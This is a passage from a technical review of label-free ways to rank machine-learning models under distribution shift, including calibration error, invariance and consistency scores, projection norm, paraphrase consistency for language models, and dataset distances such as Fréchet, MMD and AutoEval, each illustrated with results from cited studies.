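| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.4 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 4.8 points, or 0.048.

The ECE depends on the width of the bins. With one bin for all 1,000 scans, the underconfidence in the top rows of the table would partly cancel the overconfidence in the bottom rows, and the ECE would be only 1.6 points. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE. If every bin held a single scan, a perfectly calibrated model with about 80% confidence in each answer would have an ECE of about 32 points, because the gap in each bin would be about 20 or 80 points.

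Neural networks often give most of their predictions very high confidence, which leaves some of ECE's equal-width bins almost empty. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) avoids this by putting the same number of predictions in each bin, separately for each class. However, in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), ECE and ACE had almost the same values across several architectures and datasets.

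### Perfect calibration without useful predictions

Suppose 10% of source patients have pneumonia, and a model gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. The model always predicts "healthy" with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But it misses every case of pneumonia, and its confidence doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

A second model is right on 97% of patients. Its confidence is 95% on each right answer and 60% on each wrong one, which separates the two perfectly. Yet its ECE is about 6.7 points, so a ranking by ECE would put it below the useless model.

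*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 16 image networks tested on satellite data. A baseline that used random features instead of learned ones had an accuracy of 74%, about ten points below the averages for networks trained on satellite images and on ordinary photographs. Its ECE was 0.039, almost the same as their averages of 0.034 and 0.038.

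A developer can also change a model's ECE without changing its predicted classes by using temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out labels. A ranking by ECE may therefore reflect which developers used temperature scaling.

### Calibration in every source domain at once

The best argument for using calibration as a proxy requires several source domains. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes patients to whom a model gives a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model may look calibrated on the pooled data. But the same output corresponds to a different risk at each hospital, perhaps because the model relies on a shortcut.

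They therefore require calibration in each domain separately. For every output α and every source domain e,

P(ill | output = α, domain = e) = α

A model that meets this condition is invariant, meaning that each output corresponds to the same probability of illness in every source domain. Conversely, a single adjustment to an invariant model's outputs calibrates it in all these domains without raising its squared error.

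Requiring calibration at both hospitals detects a shortcut that the IRM penalty missed in an earlier example. Haze gave the right diagnosis for 90% of patients at both hospitals, while a marker was right for 89% at one and 60% at the other. If half the patients are sick and both signs point to pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is 98.6% at the first hospital and 93.1% at the second. A model that gives these patients an output no other patients get can't be calibrated at both hospitals. A model that uses only haze can be calibrated at both, as can a model that always outputs 50%.

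Wald and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. In their setting, some features have the same normal distribution within each class in every domain. The other d features are unstable, meaning that their means and covariances within each class vary between domains. A classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d domains gives the unstable features zero weight, unless those domains are related in some exceptional way. It is then also calibrated in every other domain of this kind.

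With ten unstable features, the theorem requires at least 21 source hospitals and unlimited data from each. It also does not rank the classifiers that ignore those features, such as the constant predictor. Wald and colleagues say their theory motivates the method but does not fully justify it.

The theorem also assumes that the classes are equally common in every domain. Under label shift, the condition can penalise a good model. In the haze example from the theory section, 75% of hazy scans came from sick patients at the hospital where half the patients were sick, but only 25% did at the hospital where a tenth were sick. A model that uses only haze can't be calibrated at both hospitals, even though haze is equally common among pneumonia patients at each.

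A model calibrated at every source hospital may still be miscalibrated at a new one. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives a bound under which calibration probably carries over if the target distribution resembles a mixture of the source distributions. A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner may not meet that condition.

### Selecting models by multi-domain calibration

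Wald and colleagues compared source calibration with target accuracy on Colored MNIST, using 100 models from each of three training methods. Average ECE over the source domains had a Pearson correlation of −0.92 with target accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty. One of the three methods penalises miscalibration in every source domain, so its 100 models were optimised for something close to the proxy.

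Their selection rule first recalibrates every candidate on held-out source data, so that no model is rejected just because its probabilities hadn't been adjusted. It then removes candidates whose source accuracy is below a threshold, which excludes constant predictors, and picks the remaining candidate with the lowest average ECE.

In the main setting, the shape of a digit matched the label for 75% of images in every domain. Colour matched the label for more than 75% of images in the source domains, but only 10% in the target. Choosing by source accuracy gave a model with 85.4% accuracy on the source and 11.0% on the target. With a threshold below 75%, choosing by ECE gave a model with 65.0% accuracy on the target.

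The rule's weakness is its threshold. A model that ignores colour can't exceed 75% source accuracy in this setting, so a threshold above 75% removes the models the team wants. Target accuracy dropped sharply towards 11% when the threshold was set that high. A team that didn't already know how accurate a shortcut-free model could be would have to guess where to set the threshold.

The IRM penalty worked about as well as ECE here, except at high thresholds. When shape matched the label for 95% of images, selecting by ECE gave the better model.

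On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models with lower average ECE at the source hospitals also tended to have higher accuracy at an unseen hospital. But the pool included recalibrated and fine-tuned versions of the same models, so the result partly reflects the effect of improving calibration, as well as how well ECE ranks finished models.

In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) point out that a model can be invariant without being calibrated, for example if it is overconfident by ten points at every hospital. They therefore measured how much ECE varied between domains for standard training and five versions of IRM. They stopped training early to keep the methods' target accuracies similar. The table averages their results on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS.

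| Training method | Target accuracy | Variance of ECE between domains |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 31.1 |
| Standard training | 77.4% | 13.4 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8% | 9.4 |
| IRM Game | 76.7% | 9.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5% | 17.0 |
| BIRM | 75.0% | 20.2 |

The most accurate method had the least consistent calibration. The rank correlation between accuracy and consistency is about −0.1, but with only six methods this close in accuracy, it could easily have been different. The variance used to measure consistency includes the target domain, so a team without target labels could not compute it.

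IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of a model's features. On Colored MNIST, strengthening this penalty improved both accuracy and calibration on the target data. On the more realistic datasets, Yoshida and Naganuma observed a trade-off between the two.

### How a shift changes calibration

Calibration in a single source domain is a weaker signal because it often disappears after a shift. According to Lehmann and colleagues, Ovadia and others showed in 2019 that temperature scaling works well on source data but often fails under even a moderate shift.

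Their own results show that the ranking of models by calibration also changes. They ranked the 16 networks on clean satellite images and again after adding artificial clouds. At the middle of five severity levels, Kendall's tau between the clean and cloudy rankings was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. Sensor noise changed the accuracy ranking more, with a tau of 0.05 at the same level. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but agreement with the clean ranking declined as severity rose for all three types of corruption they tried.

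Almost every network became overconfident. Neither temperature scaling fitted on clean images nor averaging five classifiers prevented this. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that some newer image models tend to be underconfident on source data and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, on shifted data, whereas older models become more miscalibrated.

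ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose model A is underconfident by six points on the source and model B is perfectly calibrated. If a shift lowers each model's accuracy by eight points more than its confidence, A becomes overconfident by two points and B by eight. Their ranking by calibration reverses, even though the shift affected both models equally.

Studies of language models mostly test whether a training method's calibration carries over to new questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics problems and improves their calibration on two other question sets, GPQA and TriviaQA, though clear errors remain. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes Llama3-8B on easy science questions and finds that its method still calibrates well on three other sets. Neither result shows that the better-calibrated of two models will be more accurate.

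A proxy can also rank models well when they are poorly calibrated on the target data. Yu and colleagues found that models were much less calibrated on RxRx1, a set of cell images, than on ImageNet-R. Yet the rank correlation between model agreement and accuracy was higher on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926).

### The reliability paradox

A shortcut can make a model look well calibrated on source data. If a marker matches the diagnosis for 95% of source patients, a model that follows it with 95% confidence has an ECE of zero. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, the same model does no better than chance.

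In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) argue that language models can appear well calibrated and still rely on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. They conclude that BERT and RoBERTa appear better calibrated but rely more on shortcuts, while DeBERTa and BART show the opposite.

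Their results are more mixed than that. Averaging their figures over the eight tasks gives the following.

| Model | Predictions relying on shortcuts | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 79.6% | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4% | 0.17 |
| ALBERT | 82.2% | 0.19 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 0.21 |
| BERT | 84.4% | 0.20 |

RoBERTa has the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest reliance on shortcuts, so the averages do not show the paradox.

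Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion on a trade-off score, which divides a model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by its share of shortcut predictions. A low trade-off score can therefore result from a low F1 alone. On irony detection, BERT relied on shortcuts least of the five models but had the second-worst trade-off score, because its F1 was only about 0.39.

Their definition of a shortcut also includes words such as "awesome" in a positive review, which would remain useful in most other reviews. The comparison does not include accuracy on shifted data, so it can't show whether the better-calibrated models do worse there.

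### Direct tests against target accuracy

Few studies test whether source calibration predicts target accuracy once source accuracy is held fixed. The largest is *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), in which Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks across nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets.

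Source ECE did not predict target error, and source error was the best predictor of all the source measures. To hold source accuracy fixed, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line predicting target accuracy from source accuracy for each pair of datasets, then correlated each measure with the residuals. No other source measure added much, including log-likelihood, which depends on both calibration and accuracy. In Vedantam and colleagues' pool, adding the entropy of source predictions did not improve on source error alone as a predictor.

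An average over many tasks can hide strong relations in opposite directions. Wenzel and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between calibration and target accuracy on one set of wildlife photographs and a strong negative one on satellite images. A team without target labels would not know which relation held for its own data.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested calibration on several additional domains, and the results only partly support Wald and colleagues. Models with better calibration on those domains had lower target error on Office-Home but higher target error on DomainNet. Their test differed from Wald and colleagues' because they trained each model on a single domain and measured calibration on domains it had not seen. Accuracy on those additional domains predicted target accuracy better than any other measure, so a hospital that can obtain labelled scans from elsewhere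 should use them to measure accuracy first.

Results also depend on which models are compared. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), ECE correlated strongly with accuracy on corrupted images among the 1,000 most accurate networks, but most such correlations disappeared among the top 4,000.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 ImageNet models. They divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary images to adjust roughly for source accuracy. Lower calibration error went with a higher ratio among convolutional networks trained on the large ImageNet-21k dataset, but there was almost no relation among those trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

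Comparing model families gave the opposite result. Vision-language models had a calibration error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for standard classifiers with matching architectures. But the vision-language models were as accurate on shifted images as on ordinary ones (74%), while the standard classifiers kept only 56% of their 81% accuracy. The vision-language models classified ImageNet images without fine-tuning on them, so ImageNet is not quite source data for them. Still, ranking this pool by calibration on ImageNet would have favored the standard classifiers, which did much worse after the shift.

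## Rotation prediction and consistency under augmentation

Calibration on source data doesn't use the target inputs, but a hospital can alter its unlabelled scans to learn something about a model. If it rotates a scan, it knows the angle and can check whether the model predicts that angle correctly. If it darkens a scan slightly, the diagnosis stays the same, so a model that changes its prediction must be wrong about at least one of the two versions.

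### Rotation prediction

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained networks on two tasks at once. Shared layers compute an image's features. One final layer uses them to predict the object's class, and another predicts whether the image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The training loss is

classification loss + average rotation loss over the four angles

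Rotation accuracy is how often the network predicts the correct angle when each new image is shown in all four rotations. Rotation prediction and classification use the same features, so a shift that makes those features less useful should lower accuracy on both tasks.

Deng and colleagues tested whether rotation accuracy tracks class accuracy, using 500 altered versions each of CIFAR-10 and a set of everyday photographs from COCO. Across these versions, a single network's rotation accuracy and class accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on COCO. A line fitted to the COCO versions predicted accuracy on three other photo collections with a typical error of 2.7 percentage points. The approach did worse on handwritten digits, predicting 53.1% accuracy on a postal collection where the true accuracy was 65.5%.

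These results compare datasets rather than models. The paper also lists both accuracies for five networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which allows a small comparison across models.

| Network | Rotation accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.07% | 92.51% |
| VGG11 | 91.32% | 92.53% |
| DenseNet-40 | 91.28% | 94.75% |
| ResNet-44 | 88.81% | 93.73% |
| ResNet-26 | 87.84% | 92.84% |

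Across the five networks, without shift, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy have a rank correlation of −0.6. Choosing by rotation accuracy picks the worst network, which is 2.2 points less accurate than the best. With only five networks, the negative correlation could be due to chance. For each network, however, the two accuracies had a correlation of at least 0.975 across the altered test sets. The contrast probably comes from model-specific bias, since each network has its own line relating the two accuracies.

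Rotation prediction also doesn't suit a hospital that downloads finished models, because the rotation layer has to be trained together with the classifier. Rotation can't be predicted for objects that look the same at every angle, such as balls. Chest X-rays are probably too easy, since almost any model could learn to recognise their orientation, leaving little difference between candidates. Performance on jigsaw puzzles made from the images also tracked classification accuracy across datasets, but training on the puzzles lowered that accuracy by about two points.

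### Effective invariance

A team can measure consistency on any finished classifier. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a score called effective invariance. Let p be the model's confidence on the original image and p′ its confidence on the altered one. Then

EI = √(p × p′) if both predictions are the same class, and 0 otherwise

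Suppose a model predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.81 on a scan and 0.64 on a darker copy. Its score for that scan is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. If it had switched to "healthy" on the darker copy, the score would be zero. The model's overall score is the average over all target scans.

The score might track accuracy because altering an image moves it slightly in the model's feature space, which can change the prediction if the image lies close to the decision boundary. More images lie that close when the boundary cuts through a cluster of similar images than when it separates the target classes well.

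Measuring the distance between the two sets of probabilities is simpler but fails when the model is unsure, because a prediction that moves from 51% sick to 49% sick changes class although the probabilities hardly differ. In tests on four ImageNet sets, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of this distance, tracked accuracy well only on the ordinary images. On the three shifted sets, its Pearson correlation with accuracy was between −0.30 and 0.13, compared with at least 0.91 for effective invariance.

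The main experiment compared 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets, using two kinds of alteration: rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and removal of colour.

| Test across models | Alteration | Spearman's rho with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 models, main ImageNet sets | rotation | above 0.875 |
| 150 models, three ImageNet sets | greyscale | above 0.82 |
| 150 models, ImageNet-A and blurred images | both | 0.70 to 0.86 |
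| 90 models, CIFAR-10 and two related sets | rotation | above 0.90 |

When Deng and colleagues evaluated six models individually on corrupted versions of ImageNet, the rank correlation was even higher, above 0.93 for each model.

The model pool makes the results across models look somewhat better than they are. On the two hardest sets, 83 of the 150 models were less than 20% accurate. Most models trained only on ImageNet were scattered at this low end, and the clear trend came from models trained on more data. The paper also doesn't compare effective invariance with source accuracy, a strong baseline on mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2.

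Consistency alone did slightly worse than effective invariance on shifted images, and confidence alone did not track accuracy well. Fourteen networks trained with heavy augmentation followed the usual trend on ordinary images and artworks but not on ImageNet-A. Networks designed to ignore rotation could be another exception, since they would score well even if they were inaccurate.

### Neighbourhood invariance

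Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, use several altered copies of each input and ignore confidence. For n copies, the score is

neighbourhood invariance = (number of copies given the most common predicted class) / n

If a model labels eight of ten altered copies of a scan sick and two healthy, it scores 0.8. This score works for models that return only a class, and overconfidence can't raise it. It also works for text if the team can reword a sentence without changing its label.

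Ng and colleagues tested 3,222 models on more than 100 pairs of source and target domains. The tasks were classifying images, predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows Kendall's tau between each proxy and target accuracy. ATC is the thresholded-confidence method from the section on confidence scores.

| Task | Score | Models from one source domain | Models from several source domains | Several architectures |
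|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | random mix of image edits | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.794 |
| Images | erased patches | 0.205 | 0.107 | 0.249 |
| Images | flips and crops | 0.202 | 0.107 | 0.671 |
| Images | ATC | 0.542 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | words masked and refilled by a language model | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.588 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | ATC | 0.698 | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | simple word edits | 0.789 | 0.757 | 0.572 |
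| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | ATC | 0.570 | 0.556 | 0.445 |

The last column is closest to a hospital comparing public models. In that column, the best version of neighbourhood invariance beat ATC on images and sentence pairs but did worse than ATC on reviews.

The choice of augmentation mattered more than the choice between neighbourhood invariance and ATC. On images, one set of augmentations beat ATC and two others were much worse, and a team without target labels wouldn't know which to use. The choice became riskier as the target moved further from the source. On ordinary sentence pairs, replacing words at random gave a tau of 0.647 for RoBERTa models from several source domains. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, it gave 0.012, while simple word edits gave 0.540. For smaller networks trained from scratch, no augmentation gave a tau above 0.247 on the clinical notes.

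Part of the high correlation may come from how the researchers trained the models. In three of the four groups of text models, they trained some with randomly wrong labels to get a wider range of accuracies. Wrong labels can lower both accuracy and consistency, so the two rise and fall together. The fourth group, small networks trained on reviews without these wrong labels, still had a tau of 0.677.

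Neighbourhood invariance takes little computation. In one test on reviews, a single altered copy per input worked almost as well as 100, so limited computing time is better spent on more target inputs than on more copies.

### Consistent mistakes

A model that labels every scan "healthy" with 99% confidence, whatever the scan shows, has an effective invariance of 0.99 and a neighbourhood invariance of 1. In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with models that outline structures in microscope images. They compared each model's outlines before and after adding noise to the image. To stop empty background from dominating the score, they counted only pixels that the model marked as part of the structure in at least one version. Some poor models that marked everything or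 nothing still looked very consistent.

The method still ranked most pools of models well. Effective invariance, adapted to pixels, had an average Kendall's tau of 0.77 for 15 models that outline mitochondria and 0.62 for seven that outline cell nuclei. The nuclear norm, which had the best average in the 2025 benchmark of classifiers, reached only 0.17 and 0.09. On jaw scans from a new institution, plain consistency ranked eight models with a Spearman correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the version that includes confidence. Talks and colleagues think poor calibration explains the difference.

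They suggest also checking how diverse the predictions are across models, to catch collapsed ones. A hospital could use a dispersity score for this, though it has its own problems when one class is rare. Some mitochondria models consistently outlined the wrong structure after training that rewarded consistency. Neither check would catch this problem, which a later section discusses.

A model's predictions can also stay consistent under alteration when the model relies on a shortcut. If it relies on a marker in the corner of a scan, darkening the scan leaves the marker visible, so the prediction doesn't change. Cropping out the corner would expose the shortcut, but only a team that already suspected the marker would think to do it. Some alterations also change the right answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a good model should change its prediction.

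Talks and colleagues argue that alterations don't have to resemble the real shift, because they only test how close the inputs lie to a decision boundary. Several kinds of image edit worked about equally well in their experiments. But Ng and colleagues' results show that this doesn't hold for every task.

### Projection norm

Instead of altering the inputs, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, retrain the model on its own predictions:

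1. Use the model to label the target inputs.
2. Take the pre-trained network from which the model was made and train it on these labels.
3. Train the same pre-trained network on an equal number of source examples, and measure the distance between the two sets of weights.

The score is

projection norm = ‖θ_source − θ_target‖

where θ_source and θ_target are the two sets of weights. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

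Their explanation uses a linear model. Suppose a feature never varies in the source data but varies in the target data and affects the label. The model has learned no weight for this feature, so its outputs ignore it and its confidence can't reveal the resulting errors. But when the target data overlap less with the source, retraining on them recovers less of what the model originally learned, and the new weights end up further from the original ones. The argument assumes covariate shift. If a marker predicts disease in the source but not at the new hospital, a model that relies on the marker will use it to label the target scans, and retraining on those labels will teach the network the same rule.

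Each correlation was computed for one network across test sets, so none of them tests ranking across models. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the distance measure had an average rank correlation of 0.992, compared with 0.980 for ATC and 0.954 for rotation prediction. On sentence pairs, it had 0.727, slightly below the 0.734 for entropy. Networks with different architectures have different numbers of weights, so their distances aren't directly comparable.

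The method also needs many target inputs. On CIFAR-100, R² fell from 0.97 with 5,000 images to 0.47 with 100. The method tends to overestimate error under label shift because it is sensitive to any difference between the datasets, including harmless ones.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea across models in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*. For each class, they averaged the features of the target images, giving more weight to images to which the model assigned a higher probability of that class. They then relabelled each image with the class whose average was most similar to the image's features, and counted how often the new label differed from the model's prediction. Across 192 networks trained on product photographs and tested on webcam and camera pictures, this count had a Pearson correlation of at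 least 0.83 with the true error. The networks shared one architecture and differed only in training settings.

### Rephrasing questions for language models

Rewording a question can test a language model's consistency, much as darkening a scan does for an image model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded versions of four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but on up to 23% of questions, the model's most common result across the wordings differed from its result on the original. The researchers used a language model and a separate classifier to check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning. Human annotators reviewed a sample of about 1,250 paraphrases and agreed that 92–98% did.

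*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), is the clearest test of consistency across models. They gave 34 models multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, and measured how often a model gave the same answer to all six versions. Consistency had a Pearson correlation with accuracy of 0.79 among models with at least 16 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models.

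Some of the weakest models probably chose the same option number every time. Four of them had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, where random guessing would give 25%. Such a model would look perfectly consistent because the options always appeared in the same order, but shuffling them would reveal the pattern.

Stronger models also repeat mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of leading models on financial questions and found that 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8. Of these, 77.7% were identical in every version of the question, which is almost half of all wrong answers.

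Consistency can still help find errors in a single model's answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked models each question 50 times and compared consistency across questions, not across models. More consistent answers were more often correct in all twelve combinations of model, settings and benchmark.

Some studies use consistency to compare models directly. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) divides the number of inputs a model labels consistently by the number it labels inconsistently. Among four models, the one with the highest ratio was the most accurate in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for a random choice. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) measures how well a text is preserved after round trips, such as translation into another language and back. In most comparisons, its ranking put at least four of six models in the same place as an established translation ranking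 did.

*CancerGUIDE* (2025) is closest to the hospital's problem. It tests how well language models follow cancer treatment guidelines, and uses each model's answers over repeated runs as substitute labels. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with performance on cases labelled by experts. Pooling answers from several models didn't improve the correlation. In this field, more consistent models were also more accurate, and according to the study, the method depends on that relation.

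## Dataset distances and regression over many test sets

A hospital can also compare its scans with the source scans without running any of the candidate models. A large distance is a sign that accuracy may fall. But the distance depends only on the two datasets, so it is the same for every candidate and can't be used to rank them. In the earlier split of proxy bias, it belongs entirely to c(d), the part that cancels when we compare models on one test set.

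The distance differs between candidates when they were trained on different source data, some of it closer to the hospital's scans, or when the team measures the distance in each model's own features or outputs.

### Fréchet, domain-classifier and transport distances

The Fréchet distance summarises each dataset by the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of its features:

FD = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

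S and T stand for source and target, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula is (μ_S − μ_T)² + (σ_S − σ_T)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on the source scans, and mean 13 and standard deviation 3 on the target scans, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. A shift in a feature adds the same amount to the distance whether or not the classifier uses that feature.

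A domain-classifier distance measures how well a trained classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the usual distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Once the two datasets are perfectly separable, the distance stays at 2, so it can't distinguish a severe shift from a moderate one.

Optimal transport moves the source points onto the target points over the shortest total distance. If a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in the source and 2, 4 and 6 in the target, the points move by 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2. For two normal distributions, the smallest possible average squared move equals the Fréchet distance. COT, which ranked models well in the 2025 benchmark, is a transport distance computed from each model's output probabilities. A transport distance between the raw images would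 be the same for every model.

### AutoEval

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, proposed a way to turn a distance into an accuracy estimate, which they called AutoEval:

1. Take a labelled seed set from the source distribution that the model has not trained on.
2. Make many altered versions of the whole set by replacing the backgrounds and applying three of six edits, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The labels stay the same.
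3. For each altered set, record the model's accuracy and the Fréchet distance to the training data, measured in the model's last hidden layer.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from distance.
5. Measure the distance for the unlabelled target data and use the regression to estimate accuracy.

They made 3,000 altered sets for a digit classifier and 1,600 for a classifier of everyday objects. Across the sets, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91 for both classifiers. They fitted a linear regression and also trained a small neural network that used the feature means and compressed covariances as well as the distance. The table shows true and estimated accuracy on real target data, in percent.

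| Target data | True accuracy | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Photographs (Pascal) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Photographs (Caltech) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The linear regression underestimated accuracy on Caltech by almost 14 points. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to recognise but put the dataset at a large distance from the cluttered training images.

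Each candidate needs its own regression because the features and accuracies are specific to each model, but all candidates can share the same altered images. The linear regression worked about as well with 50 altered sets as with more, but the neural network needed far more than 50. With a seed set of 5,000 scans, 50 altered sets require 250,000 predictions per candidate, and 1,000 sets require five million.

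When each model has its own regression, even a distance that is the same for every model can help rank them. Suppose model A's accuracy is 95 − 2d at distance d, and model B's is 90 − d. A leads by 89% to 87% at a distance of 3, but B leads by 82% to 79% at a distance of 8. The ranking depends on how quickly each model lost accuracy on the labelled altered sets. Deng and Zheng tested one classifier per task, so their results don't show how well this would work for ranking.

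In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) object that such regressions need labelled data from many distributions and may fail on an unfamiliar one. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that the edits have to approximate the real variation. Their method also returns a meaningless estimate when the target contains entirely different classes.

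Later tests found a weaker link between distance and accuracy. Guillory and colleagues fitted regressions on artificially corrupted images. On other kinds of corruption, the Fréchet distance gave an average error of 3.9 points, as good as their own measure, difference of confidences. On natural shifts, no distance beat the 9.2-point error of average confidence. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) came closest, at about 10 points. Domain-classifier distances did little better than assuming no drop in accuracy, which was off by 23 points. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Deng and colleagues describe the relation between distance and accuracy as often inconsistent.

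### Putting different models' distances on one scale

A distance measured in each model's own features can differ between models, but the features have no common unit. As in the rescaling objection to sharpness, a developer can multiply all of a model's features by 10 and divide the final layer's weights by 10 without changing any prediction. This raises the Fréchet distance in the one-feature example from 10 to 1,000, so ranking by raw distance would penalise a model for having larger features.

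Dividing each feature by its standard deviation on the source data removes this effect. The distance in the example is then 2.5 whichever unit the model uses. With several features, the team can transform them so that their source covariance matrix is the identity, which also removes differences in how models mix the same information across features. Dividing by the number of features keeps a model from getting a larger distance just because its feature vector is longer.

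MMD has a similar problem. It measures the similarity of two points a and b as exp(−‖a − b‖²/w), and the width w must suit the scale of the features. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) reports MMD for datasets of questions about images, using 1,000 examples from each and a fixed width. All the values lie between 20.0 and 23.8, even for data from the training distribution. If the width is so small that no two different examples count as similar, the standard formula gives 2/1,000, which is 20 on the paper's scale. Most of each reported value is therefore probably an artefact of a narrow width.

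*OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) instead sets the width from the median distance between pairs of points. If w is the median squared distance, multiplying all the features by 10 leaves MMD unchanged.

Even in a common unit, a small distance doesn't imply high accuracy. A model may have a large distance because of features that its final layer ignores. Measuring the distance between outputs avoids this but, like the invariance penalties, gives a perfect score to a model with constant outputs. AutoEval's regressions convert each model's distances to an accuracy, and they handle units automatically because a model with larger distances gets a proportionally smaller slope.

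Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested output distances as selection rules. They used six methods that train on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. They saved 200 checkpoints per method for each of 21 transfers, then computed MMD and CORAL from the models' predicted probabilities. CORAL here compares only covariances.

| Selection rule | Weighted rank correlation with accuracy | Accuracy of chosen models |
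|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.30 | 51.6% |
| CORAL | −0.47 | 56.3% |
| Source accuracy | 0.50 | 65.6% |
| V-measure (match between predicted classes and clusters of logits) | 0.65 | 66.3% |
| Best checkpoint | – | 69.9% |

Although probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, MMD had an average regret of 18 points and CORAL of almost 14, compared with about 4 for source accuracy. These are the most favourable results for each rule, because Ericsson and colleagues reported the version that worked best on average. The distances did better when the task was locating digits in images. The models chosen by CORAL had a mean squared error of 35.6, compared with 48.8 for those chosen by source error, although CORAL's correlation with performance was only 0.12.

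### Finding a labelled dataset that resembles the target

An input distance can help a team choose which labelled data to rank the models on. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, studied 280 models that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. They ranked the models by performance on other labelled datasets and compared each ranking with the true ranking on the target. Datasets closer to the target in Fréchet distance tended to give better rankings, and the correlation between distance and ranking quality was −0.88.

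They then built a labelled set for each target by dividing a pool of existing datasets into 20 groups of similar people and sampling more people from the groups closest to the target. They measured closeness by combining the Fréchet distance with the difference in how much the features vary. They used the same pre-trained network to extract features for every comparison, so the candidates' own feature scales didn't matter.

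| Training data → target | Ranking on source data | Ranking on the constructed set |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 → Duke | 0.320 | 0.858 |
| MSMT17 → Market | 0.335 | 0.884 |
| Market → Duke | −0.119 | 0.939 |
| Market → MSMT17 | −0.173 | 0.949 |

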